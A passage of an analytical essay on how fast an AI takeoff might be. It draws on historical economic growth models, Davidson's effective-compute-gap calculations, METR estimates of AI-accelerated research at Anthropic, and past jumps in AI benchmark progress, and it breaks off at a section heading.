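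David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates *B* at 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would be complete in about 41 years, in 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because growth has recently been slower than his model predicts for an economy this large. He doesn't expect infinite output, since new ideas take time to spread and resources can run out. He reads the result as a sign that growth could change drastically in either direction.

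The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from Roodman's curve. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution also falls almost exactly on trend in a very crude plot, though AI Impacts has no considered view on the question.

Roodman's own test led him to conclude instead that growth in the 19th century did break with the past. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. When he repeated this for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to the earlier fast growth too. The four data points since 1990 are all unusually low. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth fell well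 behind the long-term trend during the 20th century.

### How good are the data?

Both accounts depend on guesses about ancient populations. Hanson takes most of his output figures from the economist Brad De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. De Long had no income data for the distant past, so he inferred incomes from population growth. Well-fed populations can double every generation, but ancient ones grew by less than 0.1% a year, so he reasoned that people must have been close to subsistence. He later wrote of this method, in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". His argument is a good reason to think incomes were low, but an output series built this way adds little independent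 information about when growth accelerated. Roodman built his own series, but its first figure also comes from multiplying a population estimate, 4 million people in 10,000 BC, by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

The population figures are no better. Newberry (2023) reviewed the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found mostly educated guesses. Many were slightly modified copies of older guesses, so close agreement among the datasets is weak evidence that they are right. One widely used source based its figures for the period before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

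Ben Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, *B* could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the value for steady exponential growth. He thinks a one-time transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

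That transition still took centuries. De Long's figures, without his adjustment for new kinds of goods, show world output growing by about 0.15% a year from 1200 to 1500, 0.37% from 1500 to 1800, 1.2% in the 19th century and 3% in the 20th. In Garfinkel's summary, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain led because expanding trade raised English wages, which gave employers a reason to save labor, and because cheap coal made machines worth running. Coal mattered little to growth before the 19th century, so much of the earlier rise must have had other causes. Garfinkel mentions crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and corn, as one cause.

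Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, argued that the most reliable data, from 1500 onward, show steady acceleration and don't fit a series of constant growth rates well. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years needn't look like one exponential replacing another.

Christiano also sees evidence that growth accelerated during the farming era, long before industry. Output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before AD 1, but De Long's estimate is only fiftyfold. Christiano accepts, however, that population estimates for AD 1 could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If output only doubled from AD 1 to 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold for the earlier period, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

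In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals one, even though any value above zero means accelerating growth. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the data are so poor that sophisticated mathematics isn't clearly better than verbal argument.

### Christiano's rule applied to the past

One can extend Christiano's rule to any period by asking whether output ever doubled in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n* years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* found only two apparent cases, both in the early millennia of farming. World output doubled this way between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. AI Impacts later warned that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, but De Long's published figures give the same two cases.

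The later case is easy to check. In billions of 1990 dollars, De Long's preferred estimates of world output are

- 0.43 in 8000 BC
- 0.77 in 4000 BC
- 1.59 in 3000 BC.

Output slightly more than doubled in the last 1,000 years. In the 4,000 years before that, it grew by a factor of 1.79 (0.77/0.43), less than a doubling, so this was a fast takeoff by the rule.

The margin is very small for numbers this uncertain. If output in 8000 BC was 11% lower than De Long estimated, the earlier doubling happened and the exception disappears. The result comes almost entirely from Kremer's population figures of 4.5 million, 7 million and 14 million for the three dates. De Long also cites one estimate of population around 5000 BC that is eight times as high as the others. If that is right, output was already higher in 5000 BC than De Long's figure for 3000 BC, and there was no jump between 4000 and 3000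 BC.

The case between 10,000 and 4000 BC has a wider margin. Output doubled in those 6,000 years, and AI Impacts estimates that the previous doubling took at least 45,000 years, more than the 24,000 that the rule allows. But the figures before 10,000 BC are even more speculative.

The industrial revolution passes the test easily. Without the adjustment for new goods, output took a little over 75 years to double after 1800, and it had already tripled in the previous 300. An earlier period came close to failing, because output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before, partly because it had fallen between 1100 and 1300. AI Impacts doesn't count this as a failure because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200.

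In Hanson's model, the transition to farming is also sharp and the transition to industry gradual, but this is not independent confirmation, because he used De Long's estimates for everything after 10,000 BC.

### From past transitions to growth after HLMI

If there is no intelligence explosion, MTAIR expects growth to enter a new exponential mode after HLMI. It estimates the speed of this growth from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which by themselves suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks, according to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. MTAIR then adjusts the estimate for how hard it is to improve intelligence. It expects faster growth if improvements are easy around HLMI, don't become much harder afterwards and have no nearby upper limit, and slower growth if these conditions fail.

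MTAIR plans to express the answer as a lognormal distribution, in which uncertainty is multiplicative. For example, if the median doubling time is one month and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, there is about a one-in-six chance that the economy takes more than ten months to double, and the same chance that it takes less than three days. A distribution this wide is more appropriate than Hanson's range of 9 to 16 days.

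Three past speedups are too few to support a narrow range for the size of the next one. Even if the next one comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank in size among the four, so the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest past values is only one half. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any regular pattern, though it considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

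The pattern also can't continue for long. Each past mode increased output by a few hundred times, or about eight doublings. If the economy doubled every two weeks in the next mode, eight doublings would take about four months. In the mode after that, it would double every two or three hours. Some limit must stop the series, and the past transitions don't show whether it comes before or after the next one.

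The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that the steady growth of the past century is not a reliable guide to the next, because growth has increased enormously at least once before. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* calls this an "ignorance perspective" and gives some probability to another large increase even without a trusted explanation of the earlier ones. Christiano similarly describes his view based on history as "maybe, maybe not".

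### Were the past transitions free of feedback?

Human progress sped up further progress during these transitions, even though no machine improved itself. Roodman illustrates this with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. People then have four times as much to reinvest, which is enough to triple every input, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth could not have accelerated in this way if technology had stayed the same or had improved at a fixed rate.

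This loop has since weakened because people in richer countries have fewer children, so extra output no longer brings a matching increase in the number of people with ideas. *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that AI able to replace human labor could restore the loop, since the number of AI workers can grow even when the human population doesn't. But if those workers also do research that leads to better AI, the takeoff no longer counts as one without self-improvement. A leap as large as the earlier ones may require AI workers to improve AI in this way.

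The objection matters less for MTAIR's estimate, which excludes only runaway feedback and still lets HLMI contribute to research, than for a strict forecast in which people do all the research. Hanson's model of machine labor, which holds the rate of technological progress fixed, gives a doubling every 18 months. That is 30 to 60 times slower than his extrapolation from history.

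## How long would takeoff last if AI did not speed up AI research?

Economic history gives no reliable figure for how long takeoff would last, so forecasters also estimate it from the inputs to AI. The most detailed attempt is Davidson's 2023 calculation, which starts from the effective compute gap. This is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson calculated how long the effective compute of the largest training run would take to grow by that factor. With people doing all the research, the answer was about 8 years in a simple version and about 12 in a fuller model. At growth rates measured since then, crossing the same gap would take about four years, if those rates can continue.

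### The distance

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Nobody had trained AI at either end of the gap, so he relied on indirect evidence.

The gap can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to full automation. Davidson's median guess for full automation was 10³⁶ operations, and the largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴, a difference of 11.5 orders of magnitude. (His summary gives 7.5, which doesn't match these inputs.) He also judged that a run 300 times larger, about 10²⁷, would not produce AI able to do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

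Language models suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's training run was roughly 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and after comparing the two, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000 in total. He also noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the gap for the whole economy should be wider than four orders of magnitude.

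Comparisons of human brain size suggest a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude in training compute. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If that relation held over a much larger range, which Davidson admits is a heroic assumption, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, and he thinks that would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need a hundred times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude, because developers usually train larger models on more data too. If training compute rose only in proportion to size, the gap would be one order of magnitude.

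AI's abilities are very uneven, but the comparison with brains treats ability as a single scale. Computers can memorize enormous amounts and never get bored, and they learn fastest where answers are easy to check. A system with those advantages might do 20% of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. This is Davidson's main reason for thinking takeoff could last more than five years.

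The gap could be small because it is often hard to reorganize a job so that a machine does only part of it. If firms can't easily use AI until it can do nearly the whole job, AI that can readily do 20% of the work must already be close to doing all of it. But the gap could be large if the hardest tasks require training on much longer problems. If AI could learn the easy tasks from ten-second examples but needed month-long ones for the rest, each month-long example would take over 200,000 times as much computation, and the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

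The estimate of four orders of magnitude is therefore a compromise between weak pieces of evidence that disagree by several orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks a gap much smaller than two orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with how gradually language models improved with scale, and a gap much larger than five is hard to reconcile with how much intelligence seems to vary with modest differences in brain size.

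### The speed, as it looked in 2023

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three things:

algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

When quantities multiply, their growth in orders of magnitude adds up. Davidson expected investment to speed up once AI could do about 6% of cognitive tasks and investors had "woken up" to its value. From then on he assumed that

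- world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, adding 0.1 orders of magnitude a year
- the largest run's share of those chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, adding almost 0.5
- computation per dollar doubles every three years at first and faster later, adding 0.1 or more
- algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, adding 0.14.

He puts the total at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slightly less than the sum of these figures, and at about 0.4 once the share stops rising. If the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take 3/0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight. The average speed is then about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

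Davidson describes this as roughly how fast takeoff would be if people used the new AI systems only for demonstrations. The fuller model gives a takeoff of about 12 years. It adds complications that slow human progress, such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it, and researchers duplicating one another's work.

The same model gives a takeoff of about five years when Davidson lets AI contribute. AI does some of the research on algorithms and chips, and it makes the economy richer, which leaves more money for training. In 10,000 simulations that Davidson ran with varying inputs, the median takeoff was about three years, and the middle 80% ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

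In these estimates, feedback shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5, a factor of about 2.5. Comparing 12 years with the simulations' median of 3 would exaggerate this effect, because the simulations also have a smaller median gap. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, and this lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

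The size of the gap affects the length of takeoff more than feedback does. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, Davidson's simple version gives a takeoff of two to three years. Developers cover half of the gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, and people cover the rest in about 2.5 years by continuing to improve chips and algorithms. There is no sudden jump in this case, and AI does none of the research. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the same method gives more than 17 years.

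### The speed in 2026

Developers have increased training compute much faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Even without counting progress in algorithms, that growth equals Davidson's entire initial rate.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which averages 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls faster, by five- to tenfold a year for leading models. But that is the cost of running models, and it also reflects competition and cheaper hardware, so it can't simply replace the 2.5-fold figure for training.

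Adding 0.7 and 0.4 gives 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, about twice Davidson's average. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 3.6 years to close. This still counts as an estimate without feedback, because people did nearly all the research in most of the years these averages cover. Some of the money came from selling AI products, but Davidson's version without feedback also allows investment to grow.

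The supply of chips limits how long growth this fast can last. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Training compute that grows fivefold a year takes up more and more of this supply. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share doubles every year. If that share has room to grow tenfold, growth this fast can last a little over three years. After that, training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips, and total speed falls to about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

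Money may run short sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output, in a little over two years. Davidson's model caps spending on the largest training run at that level. Any one run uses only part of Anthropic's computing budget, so spending on a run could keep growing for somewhat longer by taking a larger share. The cost of individual runs has also risen more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year from 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

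Chips also need electricity. Davidson cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.5 years. If their energy efficiency improves at the same rate, and the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need grows about 1.9-fold a year. That is a 24-fold increase over five years, and power stations and grid connections often take years to build.

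Slower growth in computing could slow algorithmic progress too. If part of the measured progress in algorithms came from moving to larger training runs, as it did with the Transformer, that part would shrink when runs grew more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that these gains from scale distort AI companies' own figures only slightly, because he guesses that the companies measure progress every few months. His argument doesn't apply to an average over 11 years.

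The table shows how many years takeoff would last without feedback under four sets of assumptions. In the last column, chip spending doubles every three years, computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and algorithms improve at half their recent pace.

| Effective compute gap (orders of magnitude) | Davidson's 2023 inputs | Recent growth continues | Chip supply sets the limit | Spending and algorithms slow |
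|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 10 | 19 |

The applicable column depends on when takeoff starts, and nobody has measured whether AI can already readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If that point is still several years away, developers may have used up most of their room to increase spending before they reach it, which would make takeoff longer.

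Recent training runs also lower the upper limit on the gap. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Assuming algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for five years, the same result would have taken about 5 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. Suppose Grok 4 could not readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Then the gap is at most 7.3 orders of magnitude if full automation takes 10³⁶ operations, and at most 2.3 if it takes 10³¹, as in Davidson's lower estimates. In the second case, takeoff lasts about two years or less at recent rates. So people who think full automation is close should also expect a short takeoff, even if they don't expect AI to speed up AI research.

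### Subtracting AI's help

AI now does enough of the research that the latest growth rates no longer show what people would achieve alone. The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, training compute and staffing.

The public part of the evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models. It says this may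 be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. It bases this guess mostly on the redacted evidence, and acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

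If the guess is right, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. When progress runs at twice the old rate, the acceleration equals the old rate, so removing 80% of it would leave progress at 1.2 times the old rate. Work that now takes three years would then take five. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total speedup, the work would take only 1.2 times as long without AI's help. With its higher figure of 3, the work would take 2.1 times as long.

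Suppose the old rate was 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year and scores on the index rise in step with effective compute. Takeoff across a gap of four orders of magnitude would then take roughly 1.8 years at double the old rate, even if AI's help never grew, and roughly three years at 1.2 times the old rate.

Taking AI away from researchers tomorrow would slow them down more than this, because they would return to harder problems than the ones they left. In Cotra's simple model, removing the tenfold boost to research labor would divide the pace of software progress by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If software is now improving at 2.5 times its old pace, it would fall to about 0.8 times the old pace. Hardware would keep improving as before, so overall progress would run at about 0.9 times the old rate, and a gap of four would take four years. That is close to the 3.6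 years estimated from recent growth rates before AI contributed much, so those rates are a reasonable basis for the counterfactual.

The tenfold figure for labor is uncertain. Cotra notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff report informally. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This lower bound is compatible with the staff's figure, but the range between them is wide. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

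Experiments could narrow that range if some people still worked without AI. METR has tried to compare software developers' speed with and without AI tools, but in February it called its latest data an unreliable signal (METR, 2026). More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the measured speedup will be too low. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

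The start of the acceleration is also uncertain. Anthropic concluded in August that its July models had not crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that they had. A forecaster who sets the end of the human-only period too late will count some AI-assisted progress as human progress, and so underestimate how long takeoff would last without AI speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the acceleration is much easier to see once unreleased models are included, so outsiders who rely on public releases may set the date too late.

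### Objections to the framework

Davidson's calculation assumes that AI needs only enough effective compute. It has no separate term for data or for the simulated environments in which AI practices tasks. If the later tasks required recordings of people at work that did not yet exist, takeoff could be slow even if the gap in compute were small. Davidson lists this as a limitation but replies that the error could go either way, because companies might collect the data quickly once the profits were obvious. He concedes that the supply of good data, unlike the other inputs, was not already doubling every one to three years.

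The framework also assumes that researchers improve and enlarge today's kind of AI. It can't represent a discovery such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which would make the old gap irrelevant. To allow for this, Davidson adds some probability of a jump separately, after running the model.

A less obvious problem is that the model ties the compute needed for easy tasks to the compute needed for hard ones. It calculates the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by dividing the requirement for full automation by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. With Davidson's best guesses, this comes to about 10³⁰·⁶ operations. Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more compute, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same. The requirement for full automation rises to 10³⁹ and the gap to seven orders of magnitude, and the formula lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks by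 more than a factor of ten, to 10²⁹·⁵. Investors then wake up earlier, which changes all later growth rates. The link has some rationale, because if the hard tasks are widely spread, the easy ones may be too. But a forecaster who learns something only about the hard tasks shouldn't have to change the forecast for the easy ones.

Obstacles also tend to occur together, but a forecaster who changes one input at a time treats them as independent. For example, if firms struggle to use AI for harder tasks, its developers may also earn less and invest less. Davidson's simulations link some inputs in this way, including the growth of investment in different parts of AI, but they don't cover every such connection. He thinks the links he did include may be too strong.

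Davidson expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model predicts, because the model leaves out delays. Only part of this correction applies when people do all the research, because gathering data would still take time but delays in adopting AI for AI research would no longer matter.

One of Davidson's best-known conclusions also depends on AI speeding up AI research. He argues that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve, and he found it difficult to get a longer takeoff from the model with a training requirement below 10³⁸ operations. Those results include the speedup from AI. Without it, his best guess of 10³⁶ operations gives a takeoff of 12 years in the fuller model. At the growth rates of 2026, the conclusion holds without the speedup for as long as developers can keep increasing their spending, because ten years of growth at 1.1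 orders of magnitude a year would cross a gap of 11 orders of magnitude.

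## Has AI progress jumped so far?

AI has advanced suddenly several times. The best-documented advances put it between a few months and about six years ahead of its earlier trend, short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. Ten years is a very demanding standard in a field that now sets a new record every few weeks.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, using a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. It found a smaller jump in 2007, equal to a little over five years. If programs had been gaining about 50 rating points a year, five years of progress would be 250 points, and a program with that lead would score about 80% against its opponent. A chess player would notice that difference at once, but it is only about half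 the ten-year threshold.

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Its win led most of the field to adopt neural networks. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet cut it to 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data). At the earlier rate, the 9.4-point drop to 16.4% would have taken 3.9 years, but it took one, so AlexNet was a jump of 2.9 years.

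AI Impacts also tried two other scales, the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, and found no ten-year jump on either. With the same figures, AlexNet was about four years ahead of the trend on the logarithmic scale and nearly six on the inverse scale. The choice of scale can roughly double the size of the jump. All three results depend on a prior trend estimated from a single year's improvement, so if progress in 2011 was unusually slow, AlexNet would look more sudden than it was.

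### AlphaZero and GPT-3

Some people regard AlphaZero as a jump because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method. AI Impacts did not investigate the claim but raised two doubts about its importance. First, few people may have been trying to build one system that played several games, in which case rapid progress would be unsurprising. Second, a single jump among many lines of AI research would not make another much more likely. AI Impacts would have changed its view more if AlphaZero had jumped on a measure that researchers were already working hard to improve.

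OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and people disagreed about which measure to use to judge whether it was a jump. Its error in predicting text was roughly what the trend from smaller models suggested. But it could also do short sums and learn a new task from a few examples, and it was good enough for OpenAI to sell.

People who saw no jump argued that GPT-3 confirmed the trend, that every new product's revenue starts from zero, and that anyone who looks for jumps in hindsight can find some. People who did see a jump replied that nobody had worked out beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error, so the smooth trend was little use for predicting the things they cared about.

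If forecasters know professional Go players' ratings and how fast Go programs are improving, they can predict roughly when programs will start to win. The change from losing to winning may be abrupt, but it need not be a surprise. For GPT-3, by contrast, forecasters knew the upward trend but not the level it had to reach.

### Reasoning models

The best-supported break in recent AI progress came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

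The break is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which puts models on a common scale so that researchers can compare weak and strong models even when no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

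Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In June 2024 the record was 130. By December, OpenAI's o1 had raised it to 142.7, a gain of 12.7 points in half a year. The size of that jump depends on the earlier trend:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump, after subtracting half a year |
|---|---|---|
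| Records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate, using data from December 2021 | 8 | 1.1 years |

The first row is closest to what someone could have calculated in the summer of 2024 from the leading models since GPT-4, but it covers only 15 months. The last row uses a longer history, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. That earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

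Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The method favors curves that predict later data well over curves that only fit past data.

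Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't firmly distinguish a sudden break from a gradual acceleration.

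The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not trained models for such conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect because Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well. Progress may have accelerated less in other kinds of work.

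Reasoning models' lead has come more from their faster rate of progress than from their initial jump. When they arrived, Epoch AI's trend line for them was 4.7 points above its line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The older line would have reached about 146 by November 2026, but the actual record was 174, more than four years ahead. Most of that lead built up gradually over two years, so it would not count as a jump under AI Impacts' method, which compares each advance with the latest rate of progress.

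Reasoning models are also the most relevant case for takeoff without self-improvement, because people still did nearly all AI research in 2024. They show that human researchers can find a change in training that adds a year or more of progress within months and keeps progress faster afterward.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) interprets the same event differently, fitting METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for the abilities of the underlying models and one for reasoning. The curve for the underlying models began to level off around the time of o1-preview. On this account, reasoning has driven most of the improvement since, and progress will stall unless researchers find a comparable advance. The fitted curves stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. The ECI has not flattened so far. Its record rose from 162 in June to 174 in November,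 though it measures something different from task length.

### How big would a ten-year jump be?

The ECI trend rises 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be a gain of 140 points beyond the trend. The weakest model in Epoch AI's table, a small chatbot from April 2023, scores 54, which is 120 points below the record in November 2026. A single release would have to beat the best existing model by more than that gap.

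METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's 228 software tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports updated METR figures in which the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward.

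At the slower of those rates, ten years of progress multiplies task length by about 400,000. To make a ten-year jump from a model that could do one-hour tasks, the next model would have to do tasks that take a person 200 working years. At the faster rate, the factor is about 250 million.

METR had suspected since its original report that progress sped up in 2024, a smaller break in this trend, but it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the faster trend remained. The measure is again nearing the limit of its range. METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains, so a jump by the most capable models would not affect the fitted line.

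Tests scored in percentages run out of range even sooner. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model it describes. Those two scores don't show whether progress was steady or came in one leap. The next model can gain at most two percentage points, so the test can't show a large jump.

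A search for ten-year jumps would therefore find almost nothing in recent AI, no matter how suddenly AI had advanced. A one-year jump would be a more useful standard. At METR's faster rate, such a jump would be a sevenfold increase in the length of task a model can do, from about a day's work to more than a week's.

### Mythos and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, as "a striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. It used its own version of the ECI to test for a break in the trend. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of this part of Anthropic's report, Anthropic picked an earlier model as the breakpoint, fitted one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first.

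The estimated speedup depended heavily on the breakpoint. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 4.3 times as fast with the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But in the second case the line after the break covers only two months, and a line that short will be steep if it ends at an unusually good model.

Distance from the earlier trend is a steadier measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead. It put its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, only one point above the trend, so the steeper rate did not continue. The Mythos score is less precise than it looks because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model to provide much information about its ability.

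Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by its human researchers, not to help from AI, according to *Overview*, another page of that summary. If so, this was the kind of five-month jump that could happen without self-improvement. But Anthropic did not publish enough detail about those advances for outsiders to check its explanation.

AI can jump further in a particular skill than it does on average. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The benchmarks mostly measure that skill, so they provide less evidence about whether Mythos was much better at finding the flaws.

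Research judgment is another skill that has improved faster than the average. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and expresses the results as a multiplier on computing power. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. It also began doubling with every 4.6 points on the ECI instead of every 15.7, so faster general progress doesn't explain the speedup.

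To find that break, the researchers tried every release date with at least three models on either side, and chose the one where using two lines instead of one improved the fit most. Searching many dates for the best break can make a smooth acceleration look sudden. The researchers estimated that the new doubling time was probably between 1.7 and 5 months, even after allowing for uncertainty about the date. The rate has almost certainly changed, but the change may have been more gradual than a break at a single date.

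### One release on two measures

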